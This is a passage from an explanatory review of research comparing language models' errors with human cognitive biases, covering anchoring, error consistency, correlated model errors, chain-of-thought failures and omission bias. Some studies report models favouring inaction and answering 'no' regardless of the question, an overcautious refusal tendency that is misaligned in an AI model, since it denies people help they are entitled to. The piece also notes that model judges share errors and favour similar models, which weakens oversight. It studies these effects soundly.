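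Some details of the results fit this explanation better than the human one. Programmers commonly use `pass` and `raise NotImplementedError` as placeholders in unwritten functions, and the models copied these lines more often than they copied a greeting. In the anchoring experiment, the misleading function had little effect until the prompt included a line of the correct solution. The prompt then ended with text that had appeared earlier, just before the faulty lines, so a model that continues repeated text the same way as before would write the faulty lines again. When that line was added, the share of Codex's programs containing the loop rose from 12.8% to 60.6%, a sudden change that nothing in the human research predicts.

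"The model writes likely text" is too general to predict an error, though. Codex always chose the token to which it assigned the highest probability, so everything it wrote was likely text in that sense, including the correct programs. To test the explanation, someone would have to specify which patterns are common in the training data and count them, but Jones and Steinhardt did not have that data. They also point out that their experiments reveal a pattern whichever behaviour counts as correct. If a user wanted the name to override the description, Codex's 80% would be a success, and the experiment would still show which instruction Codex tended to follow.

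The four code experiments show that Codex makes these errors, but they provide much less evidence that it makes them for reasons similar to people's. The anchoring experiment provides the strongest evidence of the four, because Codex produced the predicted mixtures as well as copies, but a model that had learned to reuse nearby code could also produce such mixtures.

### Whether the anchoring was a mistake in reasoning

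The philosopher David Thorstad objects on different grounds, arguing in *Cognitive bias in large language models* that the anchoring in Codex may have been reasonable. He defines bias as a departure from a genuine standard of rationality, and counts something as a bias in a language model only if it would be one in a person. Jones and Steinhardt define human biases in much the same way, so he holds them to a standard they adopted themselves.

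His first point is about how the error arises. Jones and Steinhardt sometimes write as though Codex started from the misleading function and adjusted its answer away from it, but they recorded only its output. Psychologists once made a similar assumption about people, but for two decades, studies that tried to trace people's thinking found no sign of adjustment in the early anchoring experiments. Evidence for it appeared later in a few other cases, mainly where people supply the starting point themselves. For example, someone estimating when George Washington became president may start from 1776 and work forward.

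Thorstad also argues that the misleading functions were relevant. They had the right name and often began with lines of the correct solution, so it made sense for Codex to use them. Similarly, home buyers will pay more when the asking price is higher, but this need not be a bias, because the price is evidence of the house's value. Showing bias would require evidence that Codex relied on the functions more than it should have, which Jones and Steinhardt did not try to provide.

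Even if the functions had been irrelevant, he continues, it would have been reasonable for Codex to treat them as relevant. Its training data was mostly code whose authors were trying to be helpful, and it contained human mistakes but few attempts to trick Codex into including useless lines. A reader of a research paper likewise assumes that the author is not lying about the studies it describes.

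The argument about relevance is a strong objection to the claim that any use of the misleading function is a bias. A fall in accuracy does not refute it, because misleading evidence can make even a perfectly rational person less accurate. But the prompt also described the function to be written and gave examples of its correct output, and a program that prints its inputs contradicts both. A careful programmer would notice the conflict. One could test over-reliance directly by adding a comment that the misleading function is wrong. If the model still copied the faulty lines as often, the copying would be hard to defend as a sensible use of evidence.

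Thorstad's objection is also limited. He discusses only one of the four code experiments. In the framing experiment, the extra function came from a random problem, so his point about relevance doesn't apply, though a model might still treat everything in its prompt as having a purpose. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a 2024 summary of his work on Vanderbilt University's website (not the survey of the same name), he accepts that other researchers, using the disease problem, have found real and undesirable framing effects in language models. Even if his arguments hold, Codex's incorrect programs are still incorrect. Someone who wants to avoid losing files needs to know when Codex will delete them, even if a rational reader of the same prompt might have made the same mistake.

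### Misleading context in later models

Work on code models soon turned to a more practical version of the problem, completing code that may already contain a mistake. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four small models, including two versions of CodeGen, on half-written HumanEval solutions. The models solved between 41.1% and 54.9% of the problems when the code so far was sound, and between 0.5% and 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. The paper suggests two causes. A model may write the usual continuation as if the small change that creates the potential bug were not there. Or it may respond to the change but fail to find a way around it, because good code rarely contains such patterns. The first is almost the reverse of anchoring, since the faulty code influences the model too little.

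Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, studied real mistakes that programmers had later corrected in Java projects. They gave seven models the code before each faulty line and compared the line each model wrote next with the faulty and corrected versions. On average, each model produced about 151 correct lines and 149 faulty ones. GPT-4's accuracy was 12.27% on this code, compared with 29.85% on ordinary code. Across the models, 44.44% of the errors were identical to the original programmer's mistake. For GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, 82.61% were.

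Because the prompt stopped before the faulty line, the models couldn't have copied the error from it, so the result fits the availability hypothesis better than anchoring. Guo and colleagues suspect that the models learned or even memorised the faulty versions from public code. But the programmer had also written the faulty line after the same preceding code, so it may simply be a natural continuation. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. It also covers only one line at a time, and the researchers judged that line by its similarity to the two versions because they couldn't run the unfinished programs.

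Other tests put false information in the comments, the notes programmers write beside their code. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) generates plausible but false comments, such as one stating that a condition is never true. *CodeCrash* (2025), which tests whether models can work out what a program does, improves on this by placing false messages in either comments or print statements. Programmers normally use comments to explain the code, while the text in a print statement is no guide to how the program works. If a model makes the same mistakes with both, it is responding to the words, wherever they appear. If only the comments mislead it, a better explanation is that it has learned to trust comments, which would support Thorstad's view.

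A language model that answers factual questions provides a more direct test of learned trust. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant documents to the prompt lowered the model's scores by 30–40%, but by only 10% after it was trained on questions accompanied by irrelevant text. The model could learn to rely less on whatever was in its prompt, as one would expect if its earlier reliance came from training in which the context was usually helpful. However, the experiment did not involve code, and the smaller drop after training does not show that the original reliance was reasonable.

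Results from recent models show why researchers still need to look for a specific error. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), also a study of general questions, irrelevant text changed the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by at most 0.5 points. The largest change for GPT-5.4 was a 2.1-point fall, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Individual answers still flipped, but the changes largely cancelled out in the average. A researcher who compared only accuracy, as in the first half of each Codex experiment, would have concluded that the added text had almost no effect.

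## How to check that the resemblance is real

A model can give the same answer as a person for reasons unrelated to human judgement, or a different answer only because the test suited people better. Either result can mislead someone who has borrowed a hypothesis from psychology, but most of the causes are familiar, and a further experiment can often rule them out.

### Familiar questions and accidental wording

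The best-known problems in psychology have appeared in textbooks, articles and blog posts for decades, usually with an explanation of the mistake people make. A language model has probably been trained on many of these texts. If it gives the usual human answer to the disease problem with its original 600 people, it may be repeating those texts. A correct answer may be repeated too, since the same texts explain it. Researchers call this problem contamination. They can address it by writing new problems with the same structure but different details, as Jones and Steinhardt did when they varied the population and the fraction saved.

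A new problem may also test another ability. Webb and colleagues found that language models did at least as well as the average person on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" (The last letter moves two places, so the answer is MNQ.) Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in an unfamiliar order, which language models do badly without a tool such as a counting program. People have to track positions too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet.

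Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, think that difficulty with counting could explain the gap. A prompt that gave each letter's position would test this. If the scores recovered, counting was the obstacle. If they stayed low, the models' success with the ordinary alphabet would look more like familiarity with it.

The human answers can also be contaminated if participants use a language model to produce them. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and language models make similar mistakes in everyday reasoning, and considers whether some of the participants did this. Data collected before chatbots became common avoid this problem.

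A match may also depend on one choice of wording. In the same study, reframing a problem sometimes changed the answers of both people and models. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf describe, asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence, and also compared the probabilities the models gave to each. The models often did better on the probability comparison than on the question, so a researcher who had only asked the question would have underestimated them.

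A model can also match human choices by favoring one position in the list of options. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 vision models with people on several tasks, including picking the odd one out of three pictures. Several small models chose the same position almost every time. On one set of pictures, always choosing the first would have matched the human choice 39% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Shuffling the options and writing several versions of each prompt reveals this bias.

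### Cases where two explanations disagree

Suppose we hypothesise that an image network recognises objects by their shape, as people do. Ordinary photographs of cats can't test this, because a cat's shape and its fur nearly always appear together. Researchers therefore made pictures with the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin. People called them cats, but most networks called them elephants.

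Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes a follow-up in which a group led by Robert Geirhos trained networks on images whose textures no longer helped identify the object. These networks relied on shape. The earlier networks had relied on texture because their training images allowed it, but they could have learned to use shape.

The same approach works for most rival explanations. The researcher writes down what each one predicts and looks for an item where the predictions differ. Jones and Steinhardt did this when they gave the misleading function a different name.

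Sometimes the method of analysis could itself explain the resemblance. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf et al., 2026) studied mistakes on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a program that solves the puzzle. The researchers ran the edited programs and kept any that produced exactly that wrong answer.

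On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs that reproduced people's mistakes were on average 19.1% shorter than the correct ones. But the method itself tends to shorten programs, because it deletes any line that an edit has made useless and can never add one. LeGris and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with correct answers in place of the mistakes, and the programs shrank by only 5.2%. The remaining difference of 13.9 percentage points suggests that people settle for simpler rules.

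### When a failure comes from the test

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system does in a test (its performance) from what it can do under ideal conditions (its competence). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect things to fall and simply have poor control of their hands. A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words but never the grammar.

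Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care, and recommends three ways to make them fair:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Adversarial examples seem to show that networks see differently from people, but a network receives every detail of an image file and a human eye does not. Elsayed and colleagues looked for alterations that would fool networks even after the image had passed through a model of the retina. The alterations became visible. A cat changed to make the networks answer "dog" also looked like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
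- **Give people the machine's limits.** A network can't answer "none of these" when shown an image that looks like noise. People matched such a network's labels better than chance, as mentioned earlier, when Zhou and Firestone made them choose from the same list.
- **Fit the task to each.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a certain point, when their accuracy collapses. The accuracy of networks seemed to decline gradually. But the patches came from experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues used patches selected for networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed too.

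One difference between people and networks survived this scrutiny. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two abstract shapes were the same, and all nine performed at or near chance. Human limits could not explain the gap, because people find the task trivial, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. The networks are old, but a failure is still stronger evidence of a real difference when the obvious alternative explanations have been ruled out.

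Andrew Lampinen's study of nested grammar is a good example for language models. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the other nouns between them. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people handled difficult sentences like this better than language models did. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. To match that preparation, he put a few examples in the models' prompts. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

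The models may have learned something about the grammar from the examples, as well as what the task was. But people may have learned the same things from their training, so the original comparison can't support the claim that people are better at nested grammar.

### Two opposite mistakes

Millière and Rathkopf use the term anthropocentric bias for holding models to human standards without a good reason. One form, auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability. A model may have the ability but fail because the task makes an irrelevant demand, as in Lampinen's case. It may also fail because its computation is limited, so a model that gets a question wrong when it has to answer at once may succeed when it can write out intermediate steps. Or one process in the model may interfere with another. In one experiment, a small network learned a general method for a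 kind of addition but kept making mistakes on new sums until the answers it had memorised earlier faded.

The other form is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a system isn't really competent unless it uses the human method. A network that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person would do it that way, whereas one that has memorised a huge table of sums can't, because it fails on any sum outside the table.

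Human performance is also easy to overrate. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this anthropofabulation, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* explains as scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. The simplest protection is to give people the same test items as the model and count their mistakes.

Someone determined to defend a model could blame every failure on an obstacle. To prevent this, Millière and Rathkopf propose that an obstacle excuses a failure only if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role in its normal successes. Applying this criterion strictly requires looking inside the network, but removing the suspected obstacle is a good start. If the model still fails, the excuse is much less plausible.

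The opposite mistake, anthropomorphism, is to infer a human process from a human-like answer. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, found that anthropomorphic language was common and increasing across hundreds of thousands of research articles. They accept that it is often useful, but argue that the assumptions behind it narrow the research, such as the assumption that tests designed for people are the right tests for models.

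The same answers are weak evidence that two systems use the same process, especially when the answers are right. Two sorting programs can put a list in the same order using different steps, and comparing their outputs would not show the difference. Mistakes are more informative because there are many ways to be wrong, so different processes are less likely to make the same ones.

### Error consistency

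Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, reasoned that two systems with the same strategy should find the same items difficult. They measured this with error consistency, written κ (the Greek letter kappa). It is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, applied to whether each answer was right or wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

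Observed agreement is the share of items that both systems get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share that their accuracies would produce if their mistakes were unrelated. A κ of 0 means the systems agree no more often than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items.

Suppose a person answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a model answers 80 correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so expected agreement is 0.74. The table compares this value with an observed agreement of 0.80 and with the highest agreement possible.

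| | Chance | Observed | Greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 75 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Only one right | 26 | 20 | 10 |
| Agreement | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| κ | 0 | 0.23 | 0.62 |

Here the person and the model share five mistakes, when chance would give two. Even if the model made all ten of the person's mistakes, it would still make ten others, so the highest possible κ is about 0.62 rather than 1. The score of 0.23 is more than a third of that maximum.

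Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to the pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Pairs of people averaged 0.331, while ResNet-50, a standard image network, averaged 0.068 with people. CORnet-S, a network inspired by the brain, did no better with people, at 0.066, but it scored 0.711 with ResNet-50. The two networks' mistakes were much more similar to each other than to people's mistakes.

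### What the number leaves out

Geirhos and colleagues describe similar errors as "a necessary, but not a sufficient condition for similar strategies". Some items, such as a photograph so dark that the object barely shows, are hard for any system and raise κ whatever strategies the systems use. A low score is also ambiguous, because κ is 0 if one system makes no mistakes, regardless of how the other one works.

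κ is harder to interpret when the two systems differ in accuracy. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, imagine that one system copies some of its results from the other and produces the rest independently. If the two are equally accurate, κ is the share copied. Otherwise, the share implied by κ depends on which system copies. By their formula, the 0.23 in the example could mean that the model copied a third of its results from the person, or that the person copied about 19% from the model.

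The score is also imprecise. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, roughly as large as the gap an earlier study found between people and machines. They recommend at least 1,000 items and an accuracy near 75%. When they reanalysed that study's 52 models, the gap between people and machines remained, but every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking.

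Finally, κ doesn't depend on which wrong answer each system gave. If the correct answer is A, a model that answers B and a person who answers C count as agreeing. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the number of questions on which both give the same wrong answer divided by the number on which at least one is wrong. In the example, at least one is wrong on 25 questions. If the two gave the same wrong answer on three of the five they both missed, the score would be 3/25, or 0.12.

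*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) uses a measure called CAPA, which compares the probabilities that two models give to every option. If one model splits its probability 49 to 51 between two options and another splits it 51 to 49, they choose different answers but are nearly identical. CAPA captures this similarity, which a measure based on their final choices would miss.

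### How closely people and current models agree

Athreya and Malladi applied the error-consistency method to 80 silhouettes of objects such as bears and bicycles, using ten people's answers from an earlier experiment. Of their 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of those were as consistent with people as people were with each other (0.489). Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, ranked highest of the four. The other 30 had a median consistency of 78% of the human figure.

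A model can now be better than people at a task and still make mistakes in much the same places as they do, which none of the networks tested in 2020 did. But 80 images are far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend, so the ranking of the leading models isn't very reliable. The result also doesn't extend to other tasks, since models that matched human choices well on one of the study's tasks often didn't match them well on another.

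Agreement was much lower on questions that required searching a collection of documents. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both answered about 82% correctly, so unequal accuracy did not complicate the comparison, yet κ was only 0.24. Across all the models, κ ranged from 0.06 to 0.24. When only the people failed, they had usually misunderstood something, but when only the model failed, it had failed to find the right document as often as it had misunderstood something. A hypothesis based on how people read might predict the misunderstandings, but it would not predict the search failures.

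*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found much closer agreement between a model and people than there was in document search. In 15 of 22 combinations of question type and format, the answers of a small model, Gemma 4 12B, correlated with individual participants' answers as strongly as the participants' answers correlated with each other. The match may be closer because everyday reasoning probably depends on associations that a model can learn from ordinary text.

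People and models can also make the same kinds of mistake without making them on the same items. LeGris and colleagues found that both tend to oversimplify the rule in an ARC puzzle, or to adopt one that fits only some of the examples. How much the models simplified varied with their reasoning effort, so the resemblance depends partly on a setting that the experimenter controls. The method searched only for rules close to the correct one and reproduced only about half of the mistakes. People and models may be less alike in the other half.

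### Other models as the reference

Language models agree with one another more than their different makers and designs might suggest. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average; random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had neither in common. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA.

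Random choice is a weak baseline, because almost everyone finds some wrong options tempting. Mistakes in the answer key can also make good models look wrong together, and they probably account for a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's preference for certain option positions. GPT-4.1 and several Claude models still shared some confident errors, but in one comparison both models were wrong on only 12 questions, too few to rule out chance. To learn whether models agree more than people do, researchers would need people's wrong answers to the same questions.

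Whatever its cause, the overlap can limit the benefit of combining models' answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions.

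A well-studied model is therefore a useful reference system for a new one, and its known errors are an obvious place to start. It is less useful for finding errors that only the new model makes. Finding a predicted error in ten models is also weaker evidence of a general cause than ten independent confirmations would be, since the models may have learned the error from the same text.

Shared errors cause more trouble when one model marks another's answers. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a set of riddles from many cultures, individual judges agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and together they accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people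 had rejected. Adding more judges of the same kind would not have caught those answers. When researchers use models to look for an error that models may share, people need to check at least a sample of the answers, including some that every judge accepted.

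## Human judgement as the reference

Jones and Steinhardt tested code models for four human biases and GPT-3 for two. Other researchers have since tested many more models for dozens of effects from human psychology. Some effects appear in nearly every model tested, others appear in almost none, and in a few cases models show the opposite of the human effect.

### Thirty biases in twenty models

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models from eight developers on 30 biases. From a chart of 188 biases, they chose mainly those mentioned most often in management publications. They used GPT-4o to help write 200 business scenarios and fill in the details of the tests. There were five tests for each combination of scenario and bias, or 30,000 in total.

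Each test is a pair of nearly identical prompts. In one anchoring pair, a marketing manager has to set a budget level for promoting a new service, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. One prompt asks only for the level, while the other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. In its simplest form, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so answers of 6 and 3 on a seven-point scale would give 0.5. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's answer shifted in the same direction as people's answers do.

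The framing effect was positive in all 20 models, with an average of 0.41, and anchoring was positive in 19, with an average of 0.39. Of all the biases tested, 11 averaged at least 0.2, but another 11 averaged between −0.1 and 0.1, including the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). Two biases were strongly reversed. People tend to prefer keeping things as they are (status quo bias), but the models preferred change, with an average of −0.42. Investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen (the disposition effect), but the models tended to do the opposite, with an average of −0.69.

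Malberg and colleagues report finding all 30 biases in at least some models. For a few biases, the results support this only weakly. For example, reactance, the urge to resist pressure by doing the opposite, scored 0.29 in Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and no more than 0.03 in any other model.

They also found no clear link between a model's size or general ability and how biased it was. For this comparison they ignored the direction of each score, so inconsistent answers count as bias. A program that chose at random scored 0.54 on this measure, higher than any of the models, which scored between 0.30 and 0.40. A consistent model with a strong bias could therefore get the same score as an inconsistent one with almost no bias. The averages that keep the direction are more informative, because random choices cancel out in them. But no people took these tests, so the scores don't show whether a model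 is more or less biased than a person.

### Number effects without anchoring

Most of those biases concern decisions. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) looked for simpler effects, which psychologists usually detect from people's response times. GPT-3's response time depends on the length of the text, not its difficulty, so they measured its confidence instead. They defined this as the probability GPT-3 assigned to the correct answer divided by the total probability it assigned to all the relevant answers. When confidence was close to 100%, they made the task harder by putting spaces between the letters of a word.

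GPT-3 showed four effects that are also found in people. People recognise a word faster after a related word. In one version of the test, GPT-3's confidence that a spaced-out four-letter sequence was a word averaged 0.76 after a related word and 0.56 after an unrelated one. People compare two numbers faster when the numbers are further apart, and GPT-3 was more confident about distant pairs. People associate small numbers with the left and large ones with the right. In one experiment, GPT-3's confidence was 0.91 when the instructions matched this association and 0.74 when they reversed it. GPT-3 also compared the sizes of two animals more confidently when the larger animal's name was in capitals, as people do when its name is in larger type.

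None of these effects held in every case. When GPT-3 compared months, it was more confident about neighbouring months than distant ones, the reverse of the human pattern. The effect of capitals was reversed for numbers under one wording of the question but not another.

GPT-3 showed no anchoring effect. Shaki and colleagues asked it to estimate the length of a random string of 40 to 60 symbols, a quantity it could estimate but would not already know. Its estimates averaged 41.5 when the prompt first gave a number between 10 and 29, and 41.3 when that number was between 71 and 90. When the prompt instead included a worked example with a shorter or longer string, the estimates moved away from the example's length, to 45.8 after a short string and 42.0 after a long one.

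This seems to conflict with Jones and Steinhardt, who found some evidence that larger bounds pull GPT-3's estimates towards them. The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Jones and Steinhardt stated a bound on the quantity in question, and Malberg and colleagues asked about it directly, much as Tversky and Kahneman did with people. In the simplest test by Shaki and colleagues, the number was the value of another variable in a piece of code, so it had little relevance to the estimate. Their priming results fit this explanation, since a related word had no positive effect without a sentence or question to introduce it. But the worked examples were clearly relevant, and relevance doesn't explain why they pushed the estimates in the wrong direction.

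### Tasks where thinking makes people worse

Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, sometimes makes the model perform worse. Machine learning researchers had found no fine-grained pattern in these failures, so Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, turned to psychology to find one. They collected six kinds of task on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words, and tested several models on each task with and without chain-of-thought. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

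| Task | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters follows a hidden grammar | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
| Recognise a face among similar faces | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Learn categories that have exceptions | 2.9 passes through the list | 12.5 passes through the list |
| Spot a logical contradiction (one of three sets of sentences) | 53.2% correct | 93.9% correct |
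| Judge the water level in a tilted cup | 38% correct | 40% correct |
| Choose the best of four apartments (the closest choices) | 47% correct | 45% correct |

The human effect also appeared in models on the first three tasks. In the grammar task, each model saw 15 valid strings and then judged a new one. Of the eight models tested both ways, seven did worse with written reasoning and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better. The most quoted figure, a fall of 36.3 percentage points, compares OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, with GPT-4o without written reasoning. GPT-4o's own fall of 23.1 points is better evidence that the reasoning was responsible, because it compares the same model with and without reasoning. All six models in the face task scored lower with written reasoning, though two scored below chance even without it.

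The task with exceptions shows most clearly how reasoning can reduce accuracy. A model had to sort ten vehicles into two categories, going through the list up to 15 times and learning the right answer after each guess. One feature predicted the category 80% of the time, and each vehicle also had a unique licence plate. The correct answers from earlier guesses stayed in the prompt, so the model only had to match the plates. GPT-4o usually did so when it answered directly. With written reasoning, it stayed at about eight correct answers out of ten, which is what the 80% rule would give. People asked to explain the categories also tend to look for a general rule and learn the exceptions more slowly. A strongly worded instruction to match the licence plates removed the difference, so reasoning had led GPT-4o to a poor strategy, but it could still use a better one when told to.

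Liu and colleagues attribute the results on the other three tasks to differences between people and models. The people in the contradiction study had no training in logic, while models are trained on a great deal of it. In the cup task, people do better when they imagine tilting the cup, but models have no experience of movement to draw on, with or without written reasoning. People choosing an apartment saw 48 statements for four seconds each and could not remember them all, while a model has access to its entire prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the easiest apartment choices rose from 81% to 95% with written reasoning.

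These explanations are plausible, and the paper gives psychological reasons to expect them. They also imply, for example, that a model that could see each apartment's description only once should start to have the same problem as humans. But knowledge of logic doesn't explain the mixed results on the contradiction task, where two of the models that did best without written reasoning, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, usually did worse with it.

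Liu and colleagues tested whether human failures are a better guide than chance by comparing their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without written reasoning. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier comparisons, and none had as large an average fall in performance. This is good evidence that the six tasks were unusual, but weaker evidence for the general method, because the 50 results come from only six tasks and several models often failed the same task. A stronger test would use many more tasks from psychology and count each task only once.

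### Doing nothing and answering no

People tend to judge harm caused by an action more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), a news report on the study, describes four experiments. In the first, 285 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, considered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to expose wrongdoing at work, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The models preferred inaction in the moral dilemmas more than people did.

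The models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model contradicts itself if it answers "no" both when asked whether it would leave the call to help and when asked whether it would stay on the call rather than help. People did not show this tendency. A second experiment, with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, again found both biases in the models.

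Inaction and "no" often go together, so a test for omission bias has to vary them separately. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) presents a larger test that does not do this. In one of its 218 dilemmas, a driver has hit a deer and a friend can end the deer's suffering. In one version, the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the other, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop them. Doing nothing leads to a different outcome in each version, so a model that chooses inaction both times isn't choosing by the outcome. But inaction means answering "no" both times, so a model with no bias towards inaction that answered "no" to everything would get the highest possible score. Adding a third version, where the question is whether to let the friend go ahead, would separate a bias towards inaction from a bias towards "no", because inaction would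 then mean answering "yes".

Subject to that caution, the scores varied widely. The share of dilemmas on which a model answered "no" to both versions was 55.0% for Google's Gemma-3-12B, 45.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also inconsistent, but mostly in the other direction, answering "yes" to both versions 22.7% of the time. Larger models had lower scores than smaller ones in each of the three families compared. For Llama 3.1, the score fell from 49.1% with 8 billion weights to 11.0% with 70 billion.

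The rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a model reached opposite conclusions when told to reason from five ethical theories in turn. The eight main models scored about 30% on average on these dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of the full set. No people answered the questions, so the study can't confirm that models have a stronger omission bias than people.

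The preference for inaction does not necessarily contradict the preference for change that Malberg and colleagues found. *CogBias* treats status quo bias and omission bias as related but distinct, and cites human experiments that separated them. Someone can prefer the current arrangement and still be willing to act to preserve it. The two studies also covered different subjects, one business decisions and the other moral dilemmas, so neither shows that models are generally cautious or generally biased toward change.

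Small changes of format can also affect moral choices. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as minor as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. Cheung and colleagues found their two biases across several models and kinds of dilemma, so the biases are less likely to be an accident of wording. The size of either bias, however, probably depends on the format.

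### Reasoning models

The earlier comparison between GPT-3 and its successors used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often wrote out their reasoning on such puzzles, which might have explained their success. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested this by telling the models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. They made more mistakes but still solved a large majority of the puzzles. The paper attributes this to well-developed intuition, but familiarity with similar puzzles could also explain it.

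Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. If human-like errors came only from answering too quickly, this reasoning should reduce them. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, extended reasoning had mixed effects. It helped when a question required understanding what someone meant in a social situation. On questions about everyday physics, and on questions that depended on which part of a sentence a word applied to, it sometimes led the model from a right first answer to a wrong one.

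*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found a similar problem in questions about what other people believe or want. Models failed more often when they reasoned for longer. This may be partly because they reason longer about harder questions, but limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, which suggests that length was part of the cause. The models also tended to start from the answer options and try to justify one. They were harder to mislead when they had to work out an answer before matching it to the options.

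Omission bias also persists in some newer models. Lee and colleagues tested five more, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, and found scores between 6.0% for GPT-4o and 25.2% for GLM-4.6. When they asked the eight main models to reason step by step, the average score fell, but the share of dilemmas answered "yes" both times rose.

So Liu and colleagues' general finding that written reasoning can lower accuracy still holds for recent models, though on different tasks. The 30 bias scores describe models from 2024 and earlier, and may not apply to current ones.

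### Why a model might behave like a person

A resemblance can have several causes, and they differ in what they predict about the next model.

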